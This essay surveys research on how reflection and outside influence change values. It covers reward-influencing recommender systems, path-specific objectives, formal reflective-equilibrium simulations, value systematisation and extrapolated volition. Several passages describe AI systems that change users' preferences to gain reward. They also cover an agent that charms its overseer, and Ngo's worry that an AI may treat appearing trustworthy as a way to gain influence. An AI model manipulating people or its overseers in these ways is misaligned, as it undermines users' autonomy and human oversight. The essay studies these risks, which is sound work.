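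The recruiter passes this check if Ana can turn down his next dinner invitation whenever she likes, even though his flattery keeps her from wanting to. The check would also need to require that her judgement be independent of his influence. It is hard to say how independent it must be, because her teacher's argument also affects what she wants to hear next.

The account may also exclude too much. The businessman who survived a plane crash and devoted himself to charity didn't choose the crash and couldn't have stopped it halfway, but few people would call his new values illegitimate. Someone might also sensibly choose a process they can't leave partway, such as a retreat where guests hand in their car keys. Ammann accepts that insisting on legitimacy sometimes means missing good changes. She also presents self-determination as a starting point, and doesn't claim that every change is either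 legitimate or illegitimate.

### Rewards that the system can change

The question is practical for anyone who designs a system that learns to satisfy its users, because the system may find it easier to change what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend a standard model of such systems, the Markov decision process. In the standard model, an agent moves between states by taking actions, and one fixed reward function scores each step. In their version, a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, the person also has a cognitive state θ, which includes anything that affects how they evaluate what happens. It has five parts:

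- a set S of states of the world;
- a set Θ of cognitive states;
- a set A of actions;
- a transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of each next pair of states after action a;
- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each θ.

The system's actions can change θ as well as s, and the same step can get different scores under different θs. If no policy is best under every θ the person could reach, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous.

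Carroll and colleagues' simplest example is Bob, whose recommender system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, he scores being shown them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores being shown them at 100. If the system then does nothing, he returns to his natural state. Doing nothing scores 0 in both states. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose evaluation should count. The table applies each to Bob, who starts in his natural state and can be influenced by the system for three steps.

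| Notion of alignment | Whose evaluation counts | Verdict for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step, as they are then | Influence him: −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | It can pay to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Influence him: 300 | Earlier selves have no say |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leave him alone: influence scores −300 | It can lock in the person's first values |
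| Natural shifts reward | The one they would have had at each step without the system | Leave him alone: influence scores −300 | The system can't help them improve on their natural course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the system must not alter how their values would have developed | Leave him alone | It excludes beneficial influence, such as teaching |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Leave him alone: influence scores −100 | It ignores later harm |
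| Privileged reward | That of one version, chosen as correct | Depends on the version | Someone must choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version's | Leave him alone | Doing nothing may be the only option |

Under ParetoUD, the system may follow a policy only if every reachable version of the person finds it at least as good as inaction. Among those policies, it picks one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another.

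Most of the notions give the verdict that many people would want in Bob's case, but not reliably. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, a system that uses initial reward will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he recovers, it will convert him back. In another example, adapted from Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. Initial reward favours pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, although each step is then worth −10 by his new values. Natural shifts reward does too, because without the system he would have gone on longing to be a poet. Privileged reward can do the same if his present values are the privileged ones.

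Making the system look less far ahead doesn't reliably help either. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases, a system that maximises real-time reward will choose to change someone if it looks far enough ahead and the change raises their average reward. If changing Ana lowers her reward by 200 now and then raises it by 1 a day, the system will change her if it plans for a year but not if it plans for a month. But a system that considers only the next step will favour clickbait, which attracts a reader today and destroys their trust later.

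More importantly for Ana, Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematical structure can also describe a case where the influence looks desirable. Suppose Bob hates physiotherapy until he has started it, and is then glad of every session. With the same numbers as before, judging by final reward now seems better, and leaving him alone seems overcautious. They conclude that the formal structure alone may sometimes not be enough to identify the correct notion of alignment. Spohn made a similar point with the travel brochure and the street hawkers.

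### Leaving some effects out

Perhaps we could avoid choosing between versions of a person by removing the system's reason to change that person. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) do this with causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and the utility it tries to maximise. The agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a path of arrows runs from a decision through that variable to the utility.

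"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" calls part of the world delicate, such as people's political beliefs and preferences, if it is hard to specify what we want it to be like and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A path-specific objective gives an agent credit only for effects that don't go through the delicate part. The designer calculates this by fixing the delicate part at the value it would have had if the agent had taken some default action.

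In one example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round scores 1. The short way would score 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in, takes the short way and scores 10. For an agent with a path-specific objective, the designer treats the person's position as delicate and calculates every score as if the person were still on the path. Pushing them then gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent will take the short way. The agent responds to changes in the delicate part of its environment but has no reason to cause them.

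Suppose the recruiter earns a commission if Ana takes the clinic post. The last column of the table shows her chance of accepting if nothing he said had changed her values.

| What the recruiter does | Chance that Ana accepts | Chance with her values fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Describes the post accurately | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Flatters her | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Gives her a sound argument for service | 0.7 | 0.3 |

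An ordinary recruiter flatters her. A recruiter with a path-specific objective describes the post accurately, which is a clear improvement, but he has no more reason to offer her a sound argument than to flatter her, because both work by changing her values. To encourage the argument, we would have to split the path through her values in two, cutting the part that goes through guilt and vanity and keeping the part that goes through her understanding. The argument then scores 0.7 and he offers it. If we instead cut the part that goes through her understanding and keep the other, the calculation works equally well and he flatters her.

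Removing an incentive also doesn't prevent side effects. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulated recommender system whose users grow more interested in whatever they see. With path-specific objectives, users' preferences drifted more slowly than with ordinary training, with little loss of accuracy. But they still drifted, as they did even when the recommendations were random. The method makes an agent safe only if influence it has no incentive to exert is unlikely to do harm.

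The designer also needs to know how the delicate part would have developed by default. In general, experiments can't reveal path-specific effects that extend over several steps, so Farquhar and colleagues estimate them in simulations or with further assumptions. The simplest approach is to freeze Ana's values as they are today, but that would give a mentor no credit for helping her outgrow them.

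### Who decides which arrows to cut?

Later work has used the same graphs to show more precisely which incentives a training method removes. *MONA* (2025) describes training an agent on the immediate reward for each action plus an overseer's approval of that action. By the path criterion, the agent has an incentive to control the state and rewards at the current step but not at later ones. A recruiter trained this way would have no incentive to cultivate Ana over several weeks. He could still have an incentive to charm the overseer today, because he has an incentive to control the approval itself.

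Such results depend on having the right graph. *Agent Incentives* (2021), which proved the criterion, notes that the causal relations must already be known and that the diagrams struggle to represent relations that change over time. This is a serious limitation for a model of reflection, because reflection can change those relations. Ana's memory of her village changed how strongly her shame affected her values, so a graph drawn on Monday would be wrong by Sunday unless the modeller had allowed for such memories.

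Even with the right graph, someone has to decide which effects to leave out. Farquhar and colleagues call deciding what is delicate "a complicated ethical decision". *Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences away from where they would have been under a baseline policy, and says that the right baseline depends on the setting. For an educational system, it might be a human tutor. Suppose Ana's Weight would have risen to 0.3 with a tutor and rises to 0.6 with the system. The difference of 0.3 counts equally against the limit whether the system argued well or flattered her. A limit of 0.2 would rule out both, but would allow flattery that produced a difference of only 0.1.

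Other papers describe the line between reflection and manipulation in words. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which classifies conversations between people and AI systems, counts a change in someone's value judgements as distorted if it doesn't reflect their authentic values. Its examples include confident moral verdicts that the person adopts uncritically. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers how to train AI systems on people's moral judgements when these shift over time. It suggests weighting a person's answers differently if the shift is legitimate, and using methods that resist noise if the answers merely fluctuate. Choosing between these requires knowing the mechanism behind the change. A causal graph can represent that mechanism, but calling a value authentic or a shift legitimate is a judgement about it.

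The graph therefore records a distinction between reflection and manipulation that someone has drawn on other grounds. It can still show Ana that she has drawn the distinction inconsistently. Suppose she disregards the recruiter's influence because it works through guilt. Her shame on Wednesday raised her concern for service by much the same path. To keep one influence and reject the other, she has to find another difference between them, such as whether the feeling would have lasted once she learned why she had it.

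## Does repeated reflection reach stable values?

If Ana's shame would fade once she understood where it came from, but her concern for patients without a doctor would not, she has some reason to trust the concern more. She could test all her values this way, by reflecting on what she wants, then on the result, and so on until further reflection changed nothing. Many philosophers have hoped that this process would end, and that the remaining values would be the ones to live by.

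### Fixed points

Let w be the weight Ana gives to service, from 0 to 1, and let R(w) be the weight she gives it after one more week of reflection. A fixed point is a weight that reflection doesn't change, so R(w) = w. The process converges if the weight reaches a fixed point or gets ever closer to it. It is path dependent if its end point depends on where it starts or on the order of its steps. The table shows three rules that R might follow.

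| Effect of one week | Starting at 0.4 | Starting at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| R(w) = 0.5w + 0.3 | 0.5, 0.55, … towards 0.6 | 0.7, 0.65, … towards 0.6 |
| R(w) = 3w² − 2w³ | 0.35, 0.28, … towards 0 | 0.90, 0.97, … towards 1 |
| R(w) = 1 − w | 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, … | 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, … |

Under the first rule, Ana moves halfway to 0.6 every week, so her starting point stops mattering. Under the second, she becomes more convinced of whatever she already leans towards. Under the third, she always ends the week persuaded by the other side. This rule has a fixed point at 0.5, but she reaches it only if she starts there.

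By the Banach fixed-point theorem, if the space of possible values is complete and each round of reflection shrinks the distance between any two points in it by at least a fixed proportion, repeated reflection converges to the same unique fixed point from any start. Reflection need not shrink distances in this way. The prices of a logical inductor, which represent the probabilities it assigns to logical sentences, also converge, but what can be proved doesn't always determine their limits.

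### A model of reflective equilibrium

Reflective equilibrium is the best-known account of how reflection on values might settle down. Nelson Goodman described the idea and John Rawls named it. In *Reflective equilibrium*, Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) summarise it as a process in which a person tries to capture their views on a subject in a few principles, then adjusts the views and the principles to each other until they fit. The views can be general or about particular cases; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes Rawls as saying that people have considered judgements "at all levels of generality".

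Critics have complained that reflective equilibrium is too vague to guide anyone. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) responds with a model that a computer can run. The model starts with a fixed list of sentences and their negations, linked by a network of valid arguments. A person's commitments are the sentences they accept. These may conflict in ways the person hasn't noticed, but they can't include both a sentence and its negation. A theory is a consistent set of sentences, called principles, and its content is everything that follows from them.

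Three measures, each with a maximum of 1, determine how good a combination of commitments and theory is.

- Account is 1 − (D/N)². D increases by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each part of the theory's content that the person isn't committed to.
- Systematicity is 1 − ((k − 1)/m)², where k is the number of principles and m the number of sentences in the theory's content. A theory with no principles scores 0.
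- Faithfulness is 1 − (L/N)², where L is the number of initial commitments that the person has dropped or reversed. New commitments cost nothing.

The overall score is a weighted sum of account, systematicity and faithfulness. In their main examples, Beisbart and colleagues give account a weight of 0.35, systematicity 0.55 and faithfulness 0.1.

The person first chooses the theory that scores highest with their present commitments, then the commitments that score highest with that theory, and repeats these two steps until neither changes anything. In a tie, they keep what they have if it is among the best options, and otherwise choose at random.

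This process always reaches a fixed point. Every change raises the score, so the person can never return to an earlier state, and a finite list of sentences allows only finitely many states. But the fixed point may not be the best possible state, because a person who changes only the theory or only the commitments can miss an improvement that requires changing both. Beisbart and colleagues call a state a full equilibrium if no state scores higher and the theory implies all of the commitments and nothing else.

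### Ana from two starting points

Here is a small network for Ana, with five sentences.

- Need: doctors should work where patients have the fewest alternatives.
- Skill: doctors should work where they will become most skilled.
- Clinic: Ana should take the clinic post.
- Year: junior doctors should spend a year in the country.
- Training: surgeons should train in large hospitals.

Given facts that Ana takes for granted, Need implies Clinic and Year, and Skill implies Training and the negation of Clinic. Need and Skill therefore exclude each other. On Monday Ana accepts Year and Training and rejects Clinic, but has no view about Need or Skill. With the weights above, the process runs as follows.

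| Step | Principles | Commitments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a theory | Skill, Year | Not Clinic, Year, Training | 0.973 |
| Adjust commitments | Skill, Year | Skill, not Need, not Clinic, Year, Training | 0.978 |
| Choose a theory | Skill | Skill, not Need, not Clinic, Year, Training | 0.986 |
| Adjust commitments | Skill | Skill, not Need, not Clinic, Training | 0.996 |

At first, Skill alone would leave too many gaps between Ana's theory and her commitments, so she adds Year as a second principle. Once she has accepted everything that follows from the two, going back to a single principle would open only one gap. Because the measures use squares, one gap lowers her score only slightly. Going back reduces account by 0.04, which takes 0.014 off the total, but raises systematicity by 0.04, which adds 0.022. In the last step she gives up Year altogether. This restores the 0.04 of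 account and reduces faithfulness by 0.04, which takes only 0.004 off the total.

Now suppose Ana starts out accepting Clinic, with everything else the same. The steps mirror the first set. She adopts Need and Training as principles, then drops Training, first as a principle and then as a commitment. She ends with Need, Clinic and Year, and rejects Skill. Both end points are full equilibria relative to their starting points, and they have the same score. The two versions of Ana agreed on Year and Training before they reflected, but afterwards they have no commitment in common.

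The outcome also depends on the weights. In the last step, dropping Year raises account by exactly as much as it lowers faithfulness, so Ana drops it only because account has the greater weight. With weights of 0.2 for account and 0.4 for each of the others, she would keep Year as a conviction her theory doesn't explain. Beisbart and colleagues note that one can't assess the common complaint that reflective equilibrium is too conservative without first setting the weights. They leave open whether the method, the topic or the individual should determine the weights.

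A third starting point exposes a weakness in the model. If Ana accepts Year and Training but has no view about Clinic, she picks one of the two at random as her only principle and drops the other. She ends with a single commitment that explains itself, and the model counts this as a full equilibrium. Need would score no higher, even though it implies four sentences, including itself, because the measure of systematicity doesn't distinguish between theories with one principle, however much they imply. Freivogel and Cacean (2024) examine this problem in *Trivial Endpoints*, an appendix to *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*. In their simulations of the original model, fewer than 1 per cent of the highest-scoring states were trivial, so the flaw matters more for small examples like Ana's than for larger networks.

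### How often do the simulations reach equilibrium?

Beisbart and colleagues tested their model on a network of seven sentences. Three of their four illustrative starting points, including one that contained a contradiction, led to the same full equilibrium. The fourth led to two equally good outcomes. They also tried 500 random sets of initial commitments on the same network, and 95 per cent of the fixed points had the highest possible score. Of these, 75 per cent were full equilibria. The figures were 88 and 65 per cent in 500 runs that used the four original starting points with random weights.

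Freivogel and Cacean tested a wider range of conditions and found much less success. They used 576,000 set-ups, combining 200 random networks of six to nine sentences, 20 starting points for each network, 36 combinations of weights and four versions of the model. *Global Optima and Fixed Points*, a chapter of their report, found that 76 per cent of the original model's fixed points had the highest possible score. But only 9.3 per cent were full equilibria, according to another chapter, *Full RE States*, and the share fell as the number of sentences grew.

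Part of the difference comes from averaging over weights that Beisbart and colleagues would not have chosen. Another part comes from squaring the gaps in the formulas. Without the squares, 23.5 per cent of the fixed points were full equilibria. In the appendix *The Tipping Line of Linear Model Variants*, Freivogel and Cacean prove that without squares, every highest-scoring state is a full equilibrium if account outweighs faithfulness. Goodman's and Rawls's descriptions don't settle whether to square the gaps, so a model of this kind can't establish how often real reflection succeeds.

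The original model is also demanding, because the person has to compare every possible theory at each step. Freivogel and Cacean tested versions in which people change their minds about only one sentence at a time, which is closer to how Ana thinks. With the squared measures, 33 per cent of the fixed points in these versions had the highest possible score. Someone who reflects in small steps can easily get stuck at a point where every small change lowers the score, although a larger change would raise it.

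Further simulations of the original model show how often different starting points lead to the same equilibrium. They cover 13,000 random networks of seven sentences, with two random starting points in each. About half of the 26,000 starting points led to at least one full equilibrium, and 77 per cent of those led to only one. In 2,444 networks, each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, but the two starting points reached the same one in only 648 of these networks (27 per cent).

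Reflection brought people somewhat closer together. Only 7 per cent of the pairs started with commitments that could all be true together, but 31 per cent of the paired outcomes were compatible in this sense. A separate test tried every possible starting point in each of 30 networks. In a typical network, 870 starting points led to full equilibrium, but they led to only 22 different end points. The model therefore rules out most combinations of views, but it doesn't rule out any single view, because in every network each sentence was accepted at some end point and rejected at another.

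Critics of reflective equilibrium have often predicted that people who start with very different views will still disagree after reflection. The simulations support the critics' claim that reflection need not lead everyone to the same views, but not their charge that anything goes. However, the simulations used random networks, and people's moral views are not random. Real people also share much of their upbringing and argue with each other, which the simulated people did not.

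### Choices along the way

In the model, the order of events hardly matters, because the person has every sentence in view from the start. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, instead model people who meet cases one at a time. Each case is a string of yes-or-no features, and a person's principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the share of features that may differ from that case.

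For Ana, the features of a job might be whether it helps people who lack care, lets her teach, has steady hours and allows research. Her principle is to accept jobs that differ in at most one feature from her central case, YYYN, which has everything except research. She then hears of a job with the features NYYY and feels strongly that she should accept it, although it differs from YYYN in two features. She can ignore the feeling, postpone the question, raise her tolerance or move her central case. If she moves it, YYYY and NYYN work equally well. Either one gives her a principle that accepts five kinds of job, but the two principles have only two kinds in common. If two people who had agreed about everything until then chose differently here, they would disagree about six kinds of job, even though both had followed the method correctly.

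In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulations, ten people reflect separately, and the procedure guarantees that each one reaches an equilibrium. They still found it "surprisingly difficult" for the group to converge on a small number of equilibria. Sharing starting principles, intuitions about cases and the order of cases all helps, but people can still diverge even with many such aids. Agreement is more likely, but not certain, when intuitions cluster around a common condition.

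Some of this path dependence comes from a simplifying rule that people in the model can never reconsider a case they have accepted or rejected, so an early choice limits all later ones. Baumgaertner and Lassiter introduced this rule to make sure everyone reaches equilibrium. If Ana could go back to old cases, she might undo an arbitrary early choice, or she might keep changing her mind without ever settling. Both can happen in real reflection, which also takes time and effort, so people have a reason to stop early with whatever views they hold at that point.

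### When one value absorbs others

The model of Beisbart and colleagues depends heavily on a preference for simplicity. Richard Ngo gives simplicity a similar role in *Value systematization*, an essay about how the values of people and AI systems might become more coherent. He defines value systematisation as learning to represent one's previous values as examples or special cases of simpler values with a broader scope. He compares it to how physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity.

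Ngo's clearest example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people, but come to care mainly about maximising welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions. In milder cases, someone extends their concern for family and friends to strangers, or turns a childhood love of winning games into a desire for large-scale achievements. The agent balances simplicity against what Ngo calls conservatism, the preservation of its existing values and goals. Utilitarians have to accept conclusions that most people find repugnant, so Ngo thinks utilitarianism mostly attracts people who care far more about simplicity.

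Conservatism and faithfulness can lead to different end points because faithfulness compares Ana's present commitments with those she started with, while conservatism compares each new state with the one before. Suppose she holds ten judgements and can simplify her values by giving up one at a time, with each simplification worth 0.06 to her. If she measures the loss from where she started, using the squared formula with equal weights, giving up the first four judgements adds losses of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07, so she stops after three. If she measures only from where she is now, the loss is 0.01 at every step, and she gives up all ten. She might never have agreed at the start to give up all ten at once. But if she had good reasons for each step, holding her to her original judgements would also be a mistake.

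It isn't obvious which simpler value will absorb an agent's existing ones. Ana cares about the clinic's patients and about the village where she grew up. She could see both as cases of helping people who have least, or of keeping rural communities alive. Either value supports the clinic, but only the first would also lead her to a refugee camp. Ngo's main worry about AI systems has the same structure. A system that has behaved acceptably while valuing emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy might come to see both as ways of gaining influence over people.

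Ngo recognises several difficulties with his account. People feel a strong urge to systematise their morals but rarely their tastes in food, so human morality may be a poor guide to other agents. A simple value can also require complicated strategies, which makes it unclear whether adopting it simplifies the agent as a whole. Simplicity also depends on the concepts an agent already has, so "doing what God wants" is a simple value only for someone who believes in God. Ngo thinks resolving this requires a better notion of simplicity, and without one the account can't predict where an agent will end up.

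Ngo expects systematisation to favour values that apply in many situations. An AI system that valued high reward in training would therefore tend to outgrow this value, because it gives no guidance once training ends, much as valuing good marks does not guide a doctor who has graduated. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, objects that the system could care about reward only if its current task counts towards training. Ngo replies that this condition has too many unclear cases to survive further systematisation. His reply assumes that the agent keeps looking for broader values, but agents can also move towards narrower ones. Someone who starts out wanting to do good in general may gradually come to care mainly about one cause. Ngo calls this value concretisation.

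### Does the end point have authority?

A process can have a unique and stable end point that nobody should respect. In Dietrich's linear model, the recruiter could flatter Ana and her colleagues every evening until they all gave service the weight he wanted, wherever they started. This process converges better than any of the reflective processes above. So if the end point of reflection has authority, that authority must come from something about the process or its result other than convergence.

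Beisbart and colleagues distinguish two views of how a process of reflection justifies its results. The first is that a process is good because it tends to lead to states with the right features, such as a few principles that account for most of a person's commitments. The second is that people are justified because they followed the right rules, wherever those rules led. They lean towards the first view, but it implies that if flattery happened to leave Ana in a full equilibrium, her new values would be as well justified as if she had reflected. The second view avoids this, but it requires an account of which rules are right.

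In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI system should aim at what people would want after idealised reflection. In his first example, Fred must choose between two boxes and wants the one with a diamond in it. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this can help Fred by giving him box B, because he would ask for it if he knew more. Yudkowsky extends the idea to what people would want if they also thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. He proposes that the system act on these extrapolated wishes only where they agree.

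He describes three ways extrapolation can go wrong. Spread is uncertainty about where it leads, muddle is conflict within the wishes it produces, and distance is how hard it would be to explain those wishes to the person as they are now. If half of the ways Ana might develop led to the clinic and half to the hospital, her extrapolated wishes would have a large spread, and the system should hold back. This makes the proposal more cautious than calculating what an ideal Ana would want and imposing it on her.

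In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith challenges the view that what is valuable for someone is whatever they would value after an idealised process of reflection. His main objection is that "idealised" could describe many different processes. Ana could read philosophy before or after spending a month at the clinic. She could think alone or with others, for a year or for a thousand years, with her present mind or an enhanced one. Many of these processes seem reasonable, and they may lead to different values.

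Ana might try to choose the procedure she would favour after ideal reflection, but she would need a procedure to identify it. Let E(p) be the procedure that Ana would recommend after going through procedure p. She could require that she still recommend p after going through it, so that E(p) = p. But such a procedure is only another fixed point, and there may be several. For example, a year of philosophy and a year in the country might each lead her to recommend the kind of year she had just had. If she uses her present attitudes to choose a procedure, the authority of the end point comes partly from attitudes that reflection was supposed to correct.

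Carlsmith thinks we can learn a great deal from idealised versions of ourselves, but that we sometimes still have to decide what to care about.

### What a defender can say

The most cautious reply is to rely only on what every reasonable procedure supports. Yudkowsky's requirement of agreement does this for groups, and Ana could apply it to her own possible futures. In the simulations, most starting points that led to a full equilibrium led to only one, so a single person might find much agreement among their end points. But the simulated people had fixed weights and a fixed network, and real procedures could change both. Across all starting points in a network, no sentence was guaranteed to survive, which is less encouraging for a proposal that covers everyone. Ana's two end points share no commitment, so she would get no guidance from a rule that relies only on agreement.

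Another reply is to accept that there are many end points and treat values that survive reflection as permissible for Ana to live by, rather than required. This fits cases like hers, where most people would respect either choice, but fits less well if someone's reflection ends in cruelty. A defender could exclude that end point by requiring reflection to reject cruelty, but would then be relying on a moral judgement that didn't come from the procedure.

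Someone who believes in objective values can instead treat the results of reflection as evidence about what those values are. If people from different backgrounds reached the same conclusion by separate routes, its truth might explain why they agreed. Path dependence would then show that some routes are unreliable, much as disagreement between thermometers shows that some are faulty. But we can check a thermometer against other measures of temperature, whereas we can only learn what is valuable through the judgements that reflection adjusts. Agreement might also come from a shared bias, such as a preference for simple principles.

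A defender can also give up the claim that the end point of reflection defines what Ana should value, and instead treat her idealised selves as advisers. She could ask one with ten years at the clinic and another with ten years at the hospital what they had noticed that she hasn't. They might agree that guilt about her village would be a poor reason to go, but still recommend different posts.
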